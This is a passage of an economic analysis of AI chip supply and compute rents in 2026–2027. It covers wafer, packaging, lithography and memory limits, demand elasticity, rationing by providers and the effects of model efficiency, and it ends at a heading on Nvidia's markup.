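In the meantime, AI chipmakers can get more wafers only if other customers give them up. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. A Rubin does 16-bit operations about five times as fast as an H100, so the extra chips would equal 3.5 million H100s, or about 12% of the 29 million H100-equivalents estimated above for the year's sales.

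### Packaging and lithography machines

Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its packaging method for AI chips, rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and companies other than TSMC can do some of it. Nvidia has used the packaging firm Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun using a method from Intel. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging would be useless without them. Packaging will therefore probably keep pace with wafers, so a forecast for 2027 doesn't need to treat it as a separate limit.

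ASML's lithography machines set a slower and firmer limit. The company could make about 70 in 2026, according to Patel, and expected to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Chip makers already had 250 to 300 machines. At that pace, the number in use would grow by about 23% in 2027 and 17% in 2030.

ASML cannot speed up production much because a few specialised suppliers make the main parts. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the roughly 18 mirrors in each machine, using a process that Patel compares to craft work.

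Making a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about two million wafer passes through these machines, counting both processors and memory. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Patel expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. For now, chip makers are shorter of floor space than of machines, but Patel expects the machines to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029.

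### Power and data centres

Data centres take less time to build than chip plants. Patel says construction takes under a year and that Amazon has finished a data centre in eight months. Large gas turbines are hard to get, but operators can generate power with ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. These usually cost more, but power is a small part of the cost of compute. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

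The largest sites are also growing faster than chip sales. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This suggests that a lack of buildings is not holding back the largest buyers, though it is weak evidence about smaller ones.

Power and construction can still delay chips for months. Patel reports that late data centres kept several cloud companies from delivering capacity they had promised. Labour is the greater worry. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, took about 5,000 workers to build at its peak, so building 36 gigawatts at once in the same way would take about 150,000. Patel expects companies to need fewer workers by assembling more of each data centre in factories.

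A forecast that compares power with chips must measure both the same way. Patel's gigawatt figures cover only the servers, and cooling and conversion losses add 20% to 30%. Epoch AI's figures include only the chips' rated power, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much.

### Why memory became the tightest limit

In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but there was almost nobody left to outbid for HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates this change to early 2025, as new US export rules shut Chinese buyers out and American demand more than filled the gap. Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

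Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones, PCs and servers. But each additional bit of HBM displaces about three bits of ordinary DRAM, or nearly four for HBM4, the newest generation, because it takes up that much more wafer area.

Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM than they used to. HBM prices are fixed in yearly contracts, while ordinary memory prices change every quarter and rose quickly in 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that by the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server memory brought in more money than a wafer of HBM (聯合新聞網, *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*). It expects the makers to decide how much HBM to produce after they see what price they can get for 2027.

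New memory plants will not add supply until late 2027 or 2028, Patel says. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building plants. Prices took about a year to reflect the growing demand from AI, the makers waited another three to six months before they started new plants, and each plant takes two years to build.

Two separate calculations suggest that HBM output will grow by about half in 2027. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, a Russian article that cites the Business Times, expects Samsung to raise its output from 12 billion to 20 billion units and SK Hynix from 18 billion to 24 billion, a combined rise of 47%. The article gives the unit as gigabytes, but it must be gigabits to fit SemiAnalysis's estimate of total demand. That would be enough for about 13 million chips in 2026 and 19 million in 2027, at 288 gigabytes per chip.

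The other calculation uses wafers. TrendForce expects HBM's share of memory wafers to rise from 22% at the end of 2026 to about 30% a year later, and Megaobzor puts growth in all memory wafers at 12%. HBM wafers would then grow by 53% (1.12 × 30/22 = 1.53). TrendForce puts HBM's share of bits at 9% and then 13%. If total bits also grew by 12%, HBM bits would grow by about 60%.

Chip designers can stretch this supply by putting less HBM on each chip. They can't replace HBM with ordinary memory, which delivers at most a twentieth of the data per second in the same space along the edge of a chip. TrendForce reports, in 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*, that several designers are considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of the planned twelve. The same memory would then equip up to 50% more chips.

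### What the memory shortage did to phones and PCs

AI companies can pay more for memory than phone and PC makers, who get what is left at a higher price. In March 2026 Patel estimated that the price of a gigabyte of phone memory had risen from $3–4 to about $12, which added about $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. The increase affects cheap phones most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers earn less on each one. Patel reported that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting production of their cheaper phones by half.

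It is uncertain how far consumer sales will fall. Patel predicted that smartphone sales would drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 to 600 million in 2027. In the same month, Chiam and colleagues' central case was a 10% to 15% fall in consumer devices.

Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026. But HBM takes three to four times the wafer area per gigabit, so the same wafers would yield only 7 to 9 billion gigabits of it, or 20% to 27% of that need. A 10% cut would meet about a tenth of the need.

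### When memory makers and analysts expect relief

Samsung told investors in July 2026 that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). In September, Han also expected a worse imbalance in 2027, because memory makers were promising more of their output to customers with long-term agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Samsung has an interest in forecasting a long shortage, since customers who fear one are more willing to sign such agreements.

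TrendForce's newer forecast shows prices rising more slowly, but not falling. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects ordinary memory prices to rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two. The 2027 increases would raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

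Shortages will probably ease later for AI chips than for phones. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027 as new contracts catch up with market prices. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and the new plants will only begin to open around then.

### Breaking down threefold growth

As a rough estimate, AI compute could grow threefold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.4, new factories 1.2, and the shift of wafers from other products to AI 1.8 (1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 3.0). The last factor cannot stay at 1.8 for long, because AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, an increase by a factor of only 1.43.

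| Case | Better chips | New factories | AI's share of wafers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold growth | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| N3 share rises from 60% to 86% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| N3 share rises from 86% to 100% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.95 |
| Share stays the same | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

At 1.7-fold growth, the computing power of the chips sold would double every 16 months, not every nine.

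The factors describe yearly production, so they should be compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth in sales, not with the growth of all chips in service. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that figure includes the surge of 2023. Threefold growth is therefore probably too high for recent years. If the first two factors are right, 2.5-fold growth implies a factor of about 1.5 for the shift of wafers to AI (2.5/(1.4 × 1.2) ≈ 1.5), which is much closer to 1.43 than to 1.8.

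The factor of 1.4 for better chips is plausible as an average. Epoch AI finds that the performance of leading chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that came from using more silicon per chip, so the gain per wafer should be smaller.

But computing power per chip, like performance per dollar, improves unevenly. Epoch AI's quarterly table from January 2026 shows that Nvidia and Google sold 2.46 times as many AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 as a year earlier, with 2.58 times the computing power. The average chip had improved by only 5%, because both companies were mostly selling the same generation of chips or slightly newer ones. By contrast, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Google shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power, a gain of about 21% per chip.

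The factor of 1.2 for new factories roughly matches the 23% growth in the number of lithography machines in 2027, but it is too high for memory, whose wafer output Megaobzor expects to grow by 12%.

It is least certain when AI will run out of capacity to take over from other products. Live in the Future, a website, cites a TrendForce estimate that AI takes 36% of N3 capacity in 2026. This is lower than SemiAnalysis's estimate, possibly because TrendForce counts fewer kinds of chip. If AI's share grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, it would reach 65% in 2027 and hit the limit in 2028. Across all of TSMC's processes from 3 to 5 nanometres, AI's share was about 12% in 2025 and would reach 70% in 2028 at the same rate, so older processes could add some supply after N3 is full. Patel argues that chips made on older processes would help less than their raw computing power suggests, because a model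 spread over more chips loses time moving data between them.

### The slowest link in 2027

On these figures, wafer supply allows about 2.4-fold growth in 2027. Memory supply allows 2.1-fold growth, with 1.5 times as much HBM and chips that do 1.4 times as much work per unit of HBM. Memory is the tighter limit, so the first estimate for 2027 is 2.1-fold growth.

If half of all new chips used memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, the same memory supply would equip 1.2 times as many chips, raising the memory limit to 2.5. Wafers would then be the tighter limit, at 2.4. A reasonable range for 2027 is therefore 2.1 to 2.4, slightly below the recent trend.

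The 1.4 gain per unit of memory is the least reliable number here. Rubin has the same amount of memory as the B300 but does roughly twice as much arithmetic, so the gain could be larger in a year when buyers switch to Rubin. It could be smaller for text generation, which is often limited by memory speed.

Much of the supply for 2027 is already in production. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and the chip enters service about a quarter after shipping. Chips that enter service during 2027 will therefore come mostly from wafers that TSMC processed between June 2026 and June 2027. A plant that opens in autumn 2027 will add almost nothing to that year's supply.

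Growth in the number of chips in service will also slow later than growth in sales. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2026 and 1.7-fold a year after that, the total computing power of all chips ever sold would still grow 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028. Slower production in 2028 would thus affect rents gradually.

### Why suppliers may build too little

High prices should encourage suppliers to expand, but a chip plant earns nothing for its first two or three years, so its owner has to guess what prices will be after it opens. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and would bring in $30 billion if the shortage lasts but only $8 billion in a glut. It is worth building only if the chance of a lasting shortage is above about 55%, because (20 − 8)/(30 − 8) ≈ 0.55. Memory makers lost money in 2023, so they have good reason to doubt that the chance is that high.

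Customers can change the decision by committing to purchases in advance. If they promised to buy enough for the plant to bring in $17 billion even in a glut, a 23% chance of a lasting shortage would justify building it. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear agreements. According to Epoch AI, some of SK Hynix's customers have offered to pay for new production lines and even for the lithography machines.

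These agreements protect the supplier but leave less for other buyers. Nvidia placed firm orders with TSMC before Google did. Patel says that when Google asked for more N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more. Patel also says that TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to ordinary processors before AI chips because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be steadier.

Planned capacity shrinks at each step up the supply chain. Patel says that each supplier plans for somewhat less than its customer asks for, in some cases only half. If AI companies want 100 units and each of three successive suppliers plans for 10% less than its customer, the last one prepares for 73. Suppliers can also be slow to invest. The boom in AI data centres began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

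Suppliers' caution may turn out to be right, because if AI companies' revenue disappoints, the plants now under construction will open as demand falls. New plants built without customers' commitments and faster growth in orders for lithography machines would be evidence that suppliers have become less cautious.

### How an estimate goes wrong

The most common way to overestimate supply is to count announced plans as output. Converting the plans into the wafers and machines they require quickly reveals the error. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts of new AI compute a year by 2028 or 2029, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 by the end of the decade. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. These plans add up to about 256 gigawatts a year, more than the 200 that all the world's lithography machines could support in 2030 if they made only AI chips.

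Spending is another poor measure of chip output. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will invest 98% more in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that the share going to memory and storage will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies invest in 2026, $53 would go to everything except memory and storage. In 2027 they would invest $150, but everything else would get $48, or 9% less. The growth in spending would go to memory and storage, where prices are rising quickly. Some of the money also pays for later years, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. If spending grows much faster than wafer output, prices or advance payments probably explain the difference.

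Using an old growth rate also inflates a forecast, because growth has slowed. Two years at the older rate of 3.3-fold a year multiply supply by about 11, while two years at the more recent 2.5-fold rate multiply it by about 6.

Underestimates often come from counting the same shortage more than once. Suppose that wafers, memory and packaging can each supply 80% of the chips that customers want. Output is then 80% of demand, because the same chips need all three. Multiplying the three percentages wrongly gives 51%. Forecasters can easily make this mistake with lithography machines, because the limits on wafers and memory already include them. A forecaster can check for the error by applying the same method to 2025 and comparing the result with Epoch AI's sales data. If the result is far below actual sales, the method has probably counted a limit twice.

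The same overlap can also make supply forecasts too high. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's Rubin chips use the same N3 wafers and the same HBM, so a jump in TPU shipments may mean fewer chips for Nvidia. Adding up each company's own growth plans can give a total larger than the available wafers and memory allow.

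## Estimating how much buyers will pay when chips are scarce

Forecasting rents from expected chip supply also requires estimates of how much demand for compute would grow if rents stayed the same and how much buyers cut back when rents rise. Nobody has measured either directly, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 narrows the plausible range for both.

### The working formula

Let D be the factor by which demand would grow in a year at a constant rent, S the factor by which supply grows, and e the price elasticity of demand. If the rent changes by a factor P, buyers want D × P^(−e) times as much compute as a year earlier. The market clears when that equals S, which gives

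P = (D/S)^(1/e)

The table works through a case in which demand would grow fourfold and supply grows threefold.

| Elasticity | Rent after one year | Rent after two such years | Spending on compute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 times | 3.16 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 1.78 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 1.15 times | 1.33 times | 3.5 times |

The formula assumes that elasticity is the same at every price, which is a fair approximation for small price changes but a poor one when rents triple.

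The formula can also be rearranged as D = S × P^e to estimate demand growth from a past change in rents. One-year H100 rents rose from about $1.95 an hour in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.40 in April 2026, a factor of 1.23, while computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold a year. Demand at a constant rent would then have grown 2.9-fold if e is 0.5, 3.2-fold if e is 1, and 3.9-fold if e is 2. These are probably underestimates, because sellers turned many customers away instead of raising prices until demand matched supply.

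### What is known about the elasticity

There is no good estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI compute as a whole. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) looked for one for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI models, and found only studies of rented cloud servers. One gave an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. A more recent study gave 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of machines, and another gave about 0.5.

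Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied tokens instead of servers, using daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many AI models through one interface. Their simplest comparison of open-source models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is biased because better models cost more and also attract more users. Comparing companies that host the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and to 1.11 with stricter controls. But much of that response comes from customers switching to a cheaper host, which doesn't change total demand, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller.

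*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That would imply an elasticity below 0.1, but the estimate has the same bias because it compares models of different quality.

The elasticity for chips also depends on the share of a token's price that covers compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If rents doubled and Anthropic passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, its prices would rise by about 15%. At a token elasticity of 1, usage would fall by about 13%, and so would this part of the demand for chips, which is a chip elasticity of about 0.2. For a company that hosts open models at close to cost,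 the elasticities for tokens and chips would be nearly equal.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify a range of 0.2 to 0.7 in its energy model, but these are assumptions, not measurements.

The elasticity is probably higher over several years, because companies take time to decide where to use AI. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* notes that OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to a reported annual rate above $40 billion in August 2026, while the price of a given level of capability kept falling. Better models and wider adoption contributed to that growth, so, as the firm acknowledges, it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

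It seems reasonable to use 0.5 to 1 for forecasts of about a year, and 1 to 2 for longer ones. The first range is better supported than the second.

### Evidence of demand in 2025 and 2026

AI developers' revenue has grown extremely fast. The table shows Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The figures come from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

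| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| End of July 2026 | more than $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |

Existing customers account for much of this growth. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express, for every $100 that customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who left.

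Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, after rising 145% in the second. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.4-fold in a year. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to competitors. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* adds that companies have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. It also reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, has risen tenfold since early August, so some of the demand Anthropic lost probably went there.

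However, revenue is a poor measure of demand for compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on compute grew 3.8-fold. A forecaster who used revenue growth for D would expect a far worse shortage than one who used growth in compute spending.

Token counts have a similar problem. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that tokens passing through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, a rate of six- to ninefold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds tenfold yearly growth in tokens both at Google and worldwide, and estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. With tenfold growth as D and 3.4-fold growth as S, the formula gives rents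 that almost triple in a year if e is 1 and rise nearly ninefold if e is 0.5, but actual rents rose much less.

Token counts are an unreliable measure of demand for compute, mainly because tokens differ widely in how much compute they need. Small models need less compute per token, and long inputs require more. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Token counts can therefore understate the growth in demand when AI agents with long inputs replace short chats.

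In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting demand to exceed capacity in both 2026 and 2027. Bank of America's analysts expect the shortage to last until at least 2029. Jassy had an incentive to emphasize strong demand because he was speaking to investors, but sold-out capacity at many unrelated providers also suggests that demand exceeds supply.

### The argument that better models make each chip more valuable

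Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The podcast host Dwarkesh argues that this will continue because smarter models earn more from the same chip, and that buyers will therefore pay more for the chip.

Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the leading labs' compute has grown threefold. If both rates continue, a lab must earn 3.3 times as much per unit of compute each year as the year before. It could do this by using more of its compute for customers and less for research, or by widening its profit margins. If neither is enough, compute must become more expensive.

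So far, Anthropic's revenue has outgrown its compute mainly because its margins widened. It kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later, while the share of its compute that served customers fell. But margins cannot widen much further. If serving costs grew threefold and revenue tenfold, Anthropic would have to keep about 95% of its revenue. Dwarkesh finds such a high margin hard to believe, so he expects rents to rise. If revenue instead grew 4.4-fold, as in the third quarter, with the same growth in costs, a 90% margin would be enough, and the case for higher rents would be much weaker.

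If one H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is about $28 an hour, or 10 to 12 times the hourly rent of $2.40 to $2.94 in spring 2026. This thought experiment shows how high rents might go, but it depends on several premises.

**One chip can produce about enough tokens for an engineer who uses AI very heavily.** Based on Epoch AI's figures for the longest inputs, one H100-equivalent could produce roughly 5.6 million output tokens a day with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 million output tokens from one of Anthropic's best models. The chip would produce somewhat fewer tokens if the best models are larger than Kimi.

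But Apple still employs the engineer who uses these tokens. Over 250 working days, $300 a day comes to $75,000 a year, less than a third of $250,000, and a good part of that $75,000 is the AI developer's margin. However, a chip can run 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a person works. If it worked at human speed for all those hours, it would do more than $1 million worth of engineering a year.

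**Pricing a chip by an engineer's salary assumes that engineering keeps its value as the supply grows.** A chip's rent depends on the least valuable work that still gets a chip, so today's salaries are a guide only while few chips do engineering. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and AI companies will have bought about 49 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If each of these chips did one engineer's work, the supply of engineering would grow to 2.6 times its current size. The rent would then fall from $28 an hour to about $11 if demand for engineering has an elasticity of 1, or to about $4 if the elasticity is 0.5.

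Dwarkesh replies that this may be the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work to do is fixed. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises and invents more. But immigrants arrive gradually, while the chips would more than double the workforce within a few years. Dwarkesh accepts that the usual finding might not hold for a change this large and sudden.

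A reader argues in a comment on the post that software is a special case because none of the work has to wait for physical processes. AI can shorten the design of a drug, for example, but the drug still has to go through trials in people. The reader guesses that the value of an H100 might fall to $50,000 a year once AI has taken over coding, which is still $5.70 an hour, about twice the rent in spring 2026.

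Cheap open models would reduce the margins of companies like Anthropic. But open models also need chips, so competition between developers could leave more of the value to the chips' owners. Open models would put downward pressure on rents only if they also needed less compute for the same work.

SemiAnalysis makes a simpler version of the argument. It estimates that AI tools return five to ten times their cost and concludes that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But even with an average return that high, many uses may barely pay for themselves, and customers would drop those first as rents rose. The $28 figure is best treated as an upper limit that rents would approach only if chips that can do an engineer's work stayed scarce relative to the work available.

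### How sellers ration, and why prices can hide a shortage

Many sellers respond to a shortage by limiting how much customers can buy. In early 2026, GitHub capped use of its coding assistant Copilot, and the coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. Anthropic tightened its limits during busy hours and temporarily doubled them during quiet ones. OpenAI announced it would close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products.

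Some rationing was unplanned. The Decoder reports that Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, or about 23 hours of outages. The cloud-service standard of 99.99% would allow 13 minutes.

The limits remained in place later in the year. The analyst Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

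Cloud companies ration chips through contract terms. According to SemiAnalysis, some large neoclouds no longer rent out single servers. Customers who sign for more than four years increasingly pay over 20% in advance, which used to be unusual. Providers can also choose their customers and set start dates. In spring 2026, the wait for new Blackwell clusters ran into June or July.

AI developers avoid raising prices because they fear losing users to competitors. But rationing also drives customers away. For example, the founder of the software company Retool preferred Claude but moved to OpenAI because of Claude's outages.

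Customers can pay much more for what they get even when the listed price stays the same. If a $200 monthly plan allows 100 hours of work by an AI agent and the seller cuts this to 60, the price per hour rises from $2.00 to $3.33, or 67%, but no price index will record the increase. A customer who needs eight GPUs for three months but has to sign for a year pays four times as much per useful hour. Subletting the GPUs for the other nine months would recover some of the cost, and SemiAnalysis has heard of customers who do this.

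The formula gives the size of the hidden shortage. With D at 4 and S at 3, a seller who keeps the price fixed can meet only 75% of demand. If e is 1, the price would have to rise 33% to clear the market. If it rises by only 15%, buyers want 3.48 times as much compute as before, and 14% of that demand goes unmet. A forecaster who sees the 15% rise and assumes the market has cleared will underestimate the shortage.

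The hidden part often appears later as a sudden increase. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving business customers from flat fees to $20 per user plus a charge for every token (BCG, *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets*). The heaviest users' bills could triple, according to *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026). Tracking only the price per token would have missed this increase.

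Rationing can also make demand look stronger than it is. Customers who fear they won't get chips later keep machines they would otherwise release, and neoclouds order hardware early to avoid further price rises. Some of this demand would disappear as soon as chips became easier to find. Waiting times, minimum terms and the share of customers who hit a limit are useful signs of a shortage, but if they all ease suddenly, part of the reason may be that buyers have stopped hoarding.

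### Who is priced out

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks four groups of token buyers by how sensitive they are to price. Independent developers and small teams are the most sensitive, followed by consumer chat services and then companies that build AI into their software. Real-time uses such as driving or medical diagnosis hardly respond to price at all. The ranking is a judgement, not an estimate, but it suggests that small developers will cut back first and that chip rents will swing more as business and real-time uses make up a larger share of demand.

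Universities often have a fixed budget for compute, so their demand has a price elasticity of exactly 1. A $500,000 grant bought 294,000 H100-hours at the one-year rental rate in October 2025 and 208,000 at the April 2026 rate. That is 29% less compute, although the value of the research had not changed.

For start-ups, the length of the contract can matter more than the hourly rent. At $2.40 an hour each, 64 H100s cost $1.35 million for one year and about $4 million for three. A 20% advance payment on the longer contract would be about $800,000, which a young company may not have. Dwarkesh expects the cost of compute to protect the leading AI developers, because a rival without revenue could hardly buy enough to catch up if rents were 15 times higher.

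Scarcity also pushes out low-value uses, such as Dwarkesh's example of short AI-generated entertainment videos. The closure of Sora is consistent with this, although OpenAI chose to close it and customers did not leave because of the price.

Ordinary users will probably not lose access to AI. Epoch AI expects them to move to smaller models, which improve so quickly that they soon match today's best models. Some people have begun to run AI agents on their own computers instead, and Chivers reports that Apple's Mac Mini, a popular machine for this, had almost sold out by April 2026.

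### Why expensive compute can favour the best models

Under the Alchian–Allen effect, adding the same fixed cost to a cheap product and an expensive one makes the expensive one relatively cheaper, so buyers shift towards it.

Suppose a task takes one GPU-hour on either of two AI models. The weaker model's developer charges $1 on top of the cost of compute, and the better model's developer charges $5. When a GPU-hour costs $2, the task costs $3 on the weaker model and $7 on the better one, or 2.3 times as much. When a GPU-hour costs $20, the prices are $21 and $25, so the better model costs only 19% more.

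The effect is stronger if the better model also needs less compute. If the weaker model takes an hour and a half per task and the better one takes an hour, the better one saves $1 of compute per task when rent is $2 an hour, and $10 when rent is $20 an hour. Its developer could keep most of that saving as profit, which is why Dwarkesh expects the leading labs' margins to rise along with rents.

However, the best models are often larger and use more compute per token, so higher rents add more to their cost. The effect on relative prices then depends on the share of each model's price that pays for compute. Suppose a leading model costs $25 per million tokens, of which $3.75 is compute, and an open model costs $2, of which $1.80 is compute. If rents double and both sellers pass on the extra cost, the leading model's price rises 15%, to $28.75, and the open model's rises 90%, to $3.80. The leading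 model still gains, going from 12.5 times the open model's price to 7.6 times, but mainly because its developer started with a wide margin, which competition could narrow.

The evidence for the Alchian–Allen effect is mixed. In December 2025, before the sharpest rise in rents, most tokens on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available, according to Demirer and colleagues. The models used for programming came closest to the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August. Rents were rising over those months, so the effect would predict a fall in that share. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

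Citadel Securities' *Tokenomics* also finds that buyers are becoming more sensitive to price and choosing cheaper models where they do not need the best. Open models improved and several developers cut their prices at the same time, so these shifts do not refute the effect. They do suggest that it is weaker than the influence of those changes, at least at 2026 rents.

### How more efficient models change the demand for compute

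When a model needs less compute per task, more tasks become worth doing, so total chip use can rise. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Suppose a new model needs 40% less compute per task and its developer passes on the whole saving. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about this much in September 2026, through better efficiency and a lower price. The table shows the effect on demand for compute, and on rents if the number of chips stays the same.

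| Elasticity of demand for tasks | Demand for compute at the old rent | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% lower | 40% lower |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | 67% higher | 29% higher |

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's elasticity is too low for a Jevons paradox in the short run, but do not rule one out over several years. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a reason it might appear. When tokens become cheaper, developers run existing software more often and also design agents that use many more tokens per task, which shifts the demand curve. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia says this is already happening, because agents call a model repeatedly for a single task.

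Predictions of very high rents usually assume a low elasticity, because a shortage then raises rents the most. But a low elasticity also makes rents fall the most when models become more efficient, which is a difficulty for these predictions.

In the first example in this section, D is 4 and S is 3. Suppose the fourfold growth counts only new demand for tasks, and better algorithms also cut the compute per task to a third, roughly the yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. If e is 0.5, demand for compute grows only 2.3-fold, and rents fall by about 40% instead of rising 78%. If e is 1, rents still rise 33%. If e is 2, demand for compute grows 12-fold, and rents double instead of rising 15%.

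D must therefore measure demand for compute after efficiency gains. Growth in compute spending, adjusted for the change in rents, is a better basis for estimating D than growth in tokens, tasks or revenue.

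## Telling a vendor's markup from scarcity and rising costs

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity, and in 2026 it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. If that margin comes from weak competition, chip prices will stay high until buyers have a good alternative, but if it comes from the shortage, prices should fall as factories open. Part of the recent rise in server prices may instead come from the memory inside the servers, which has also become more expensive.

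### The markup on a B200

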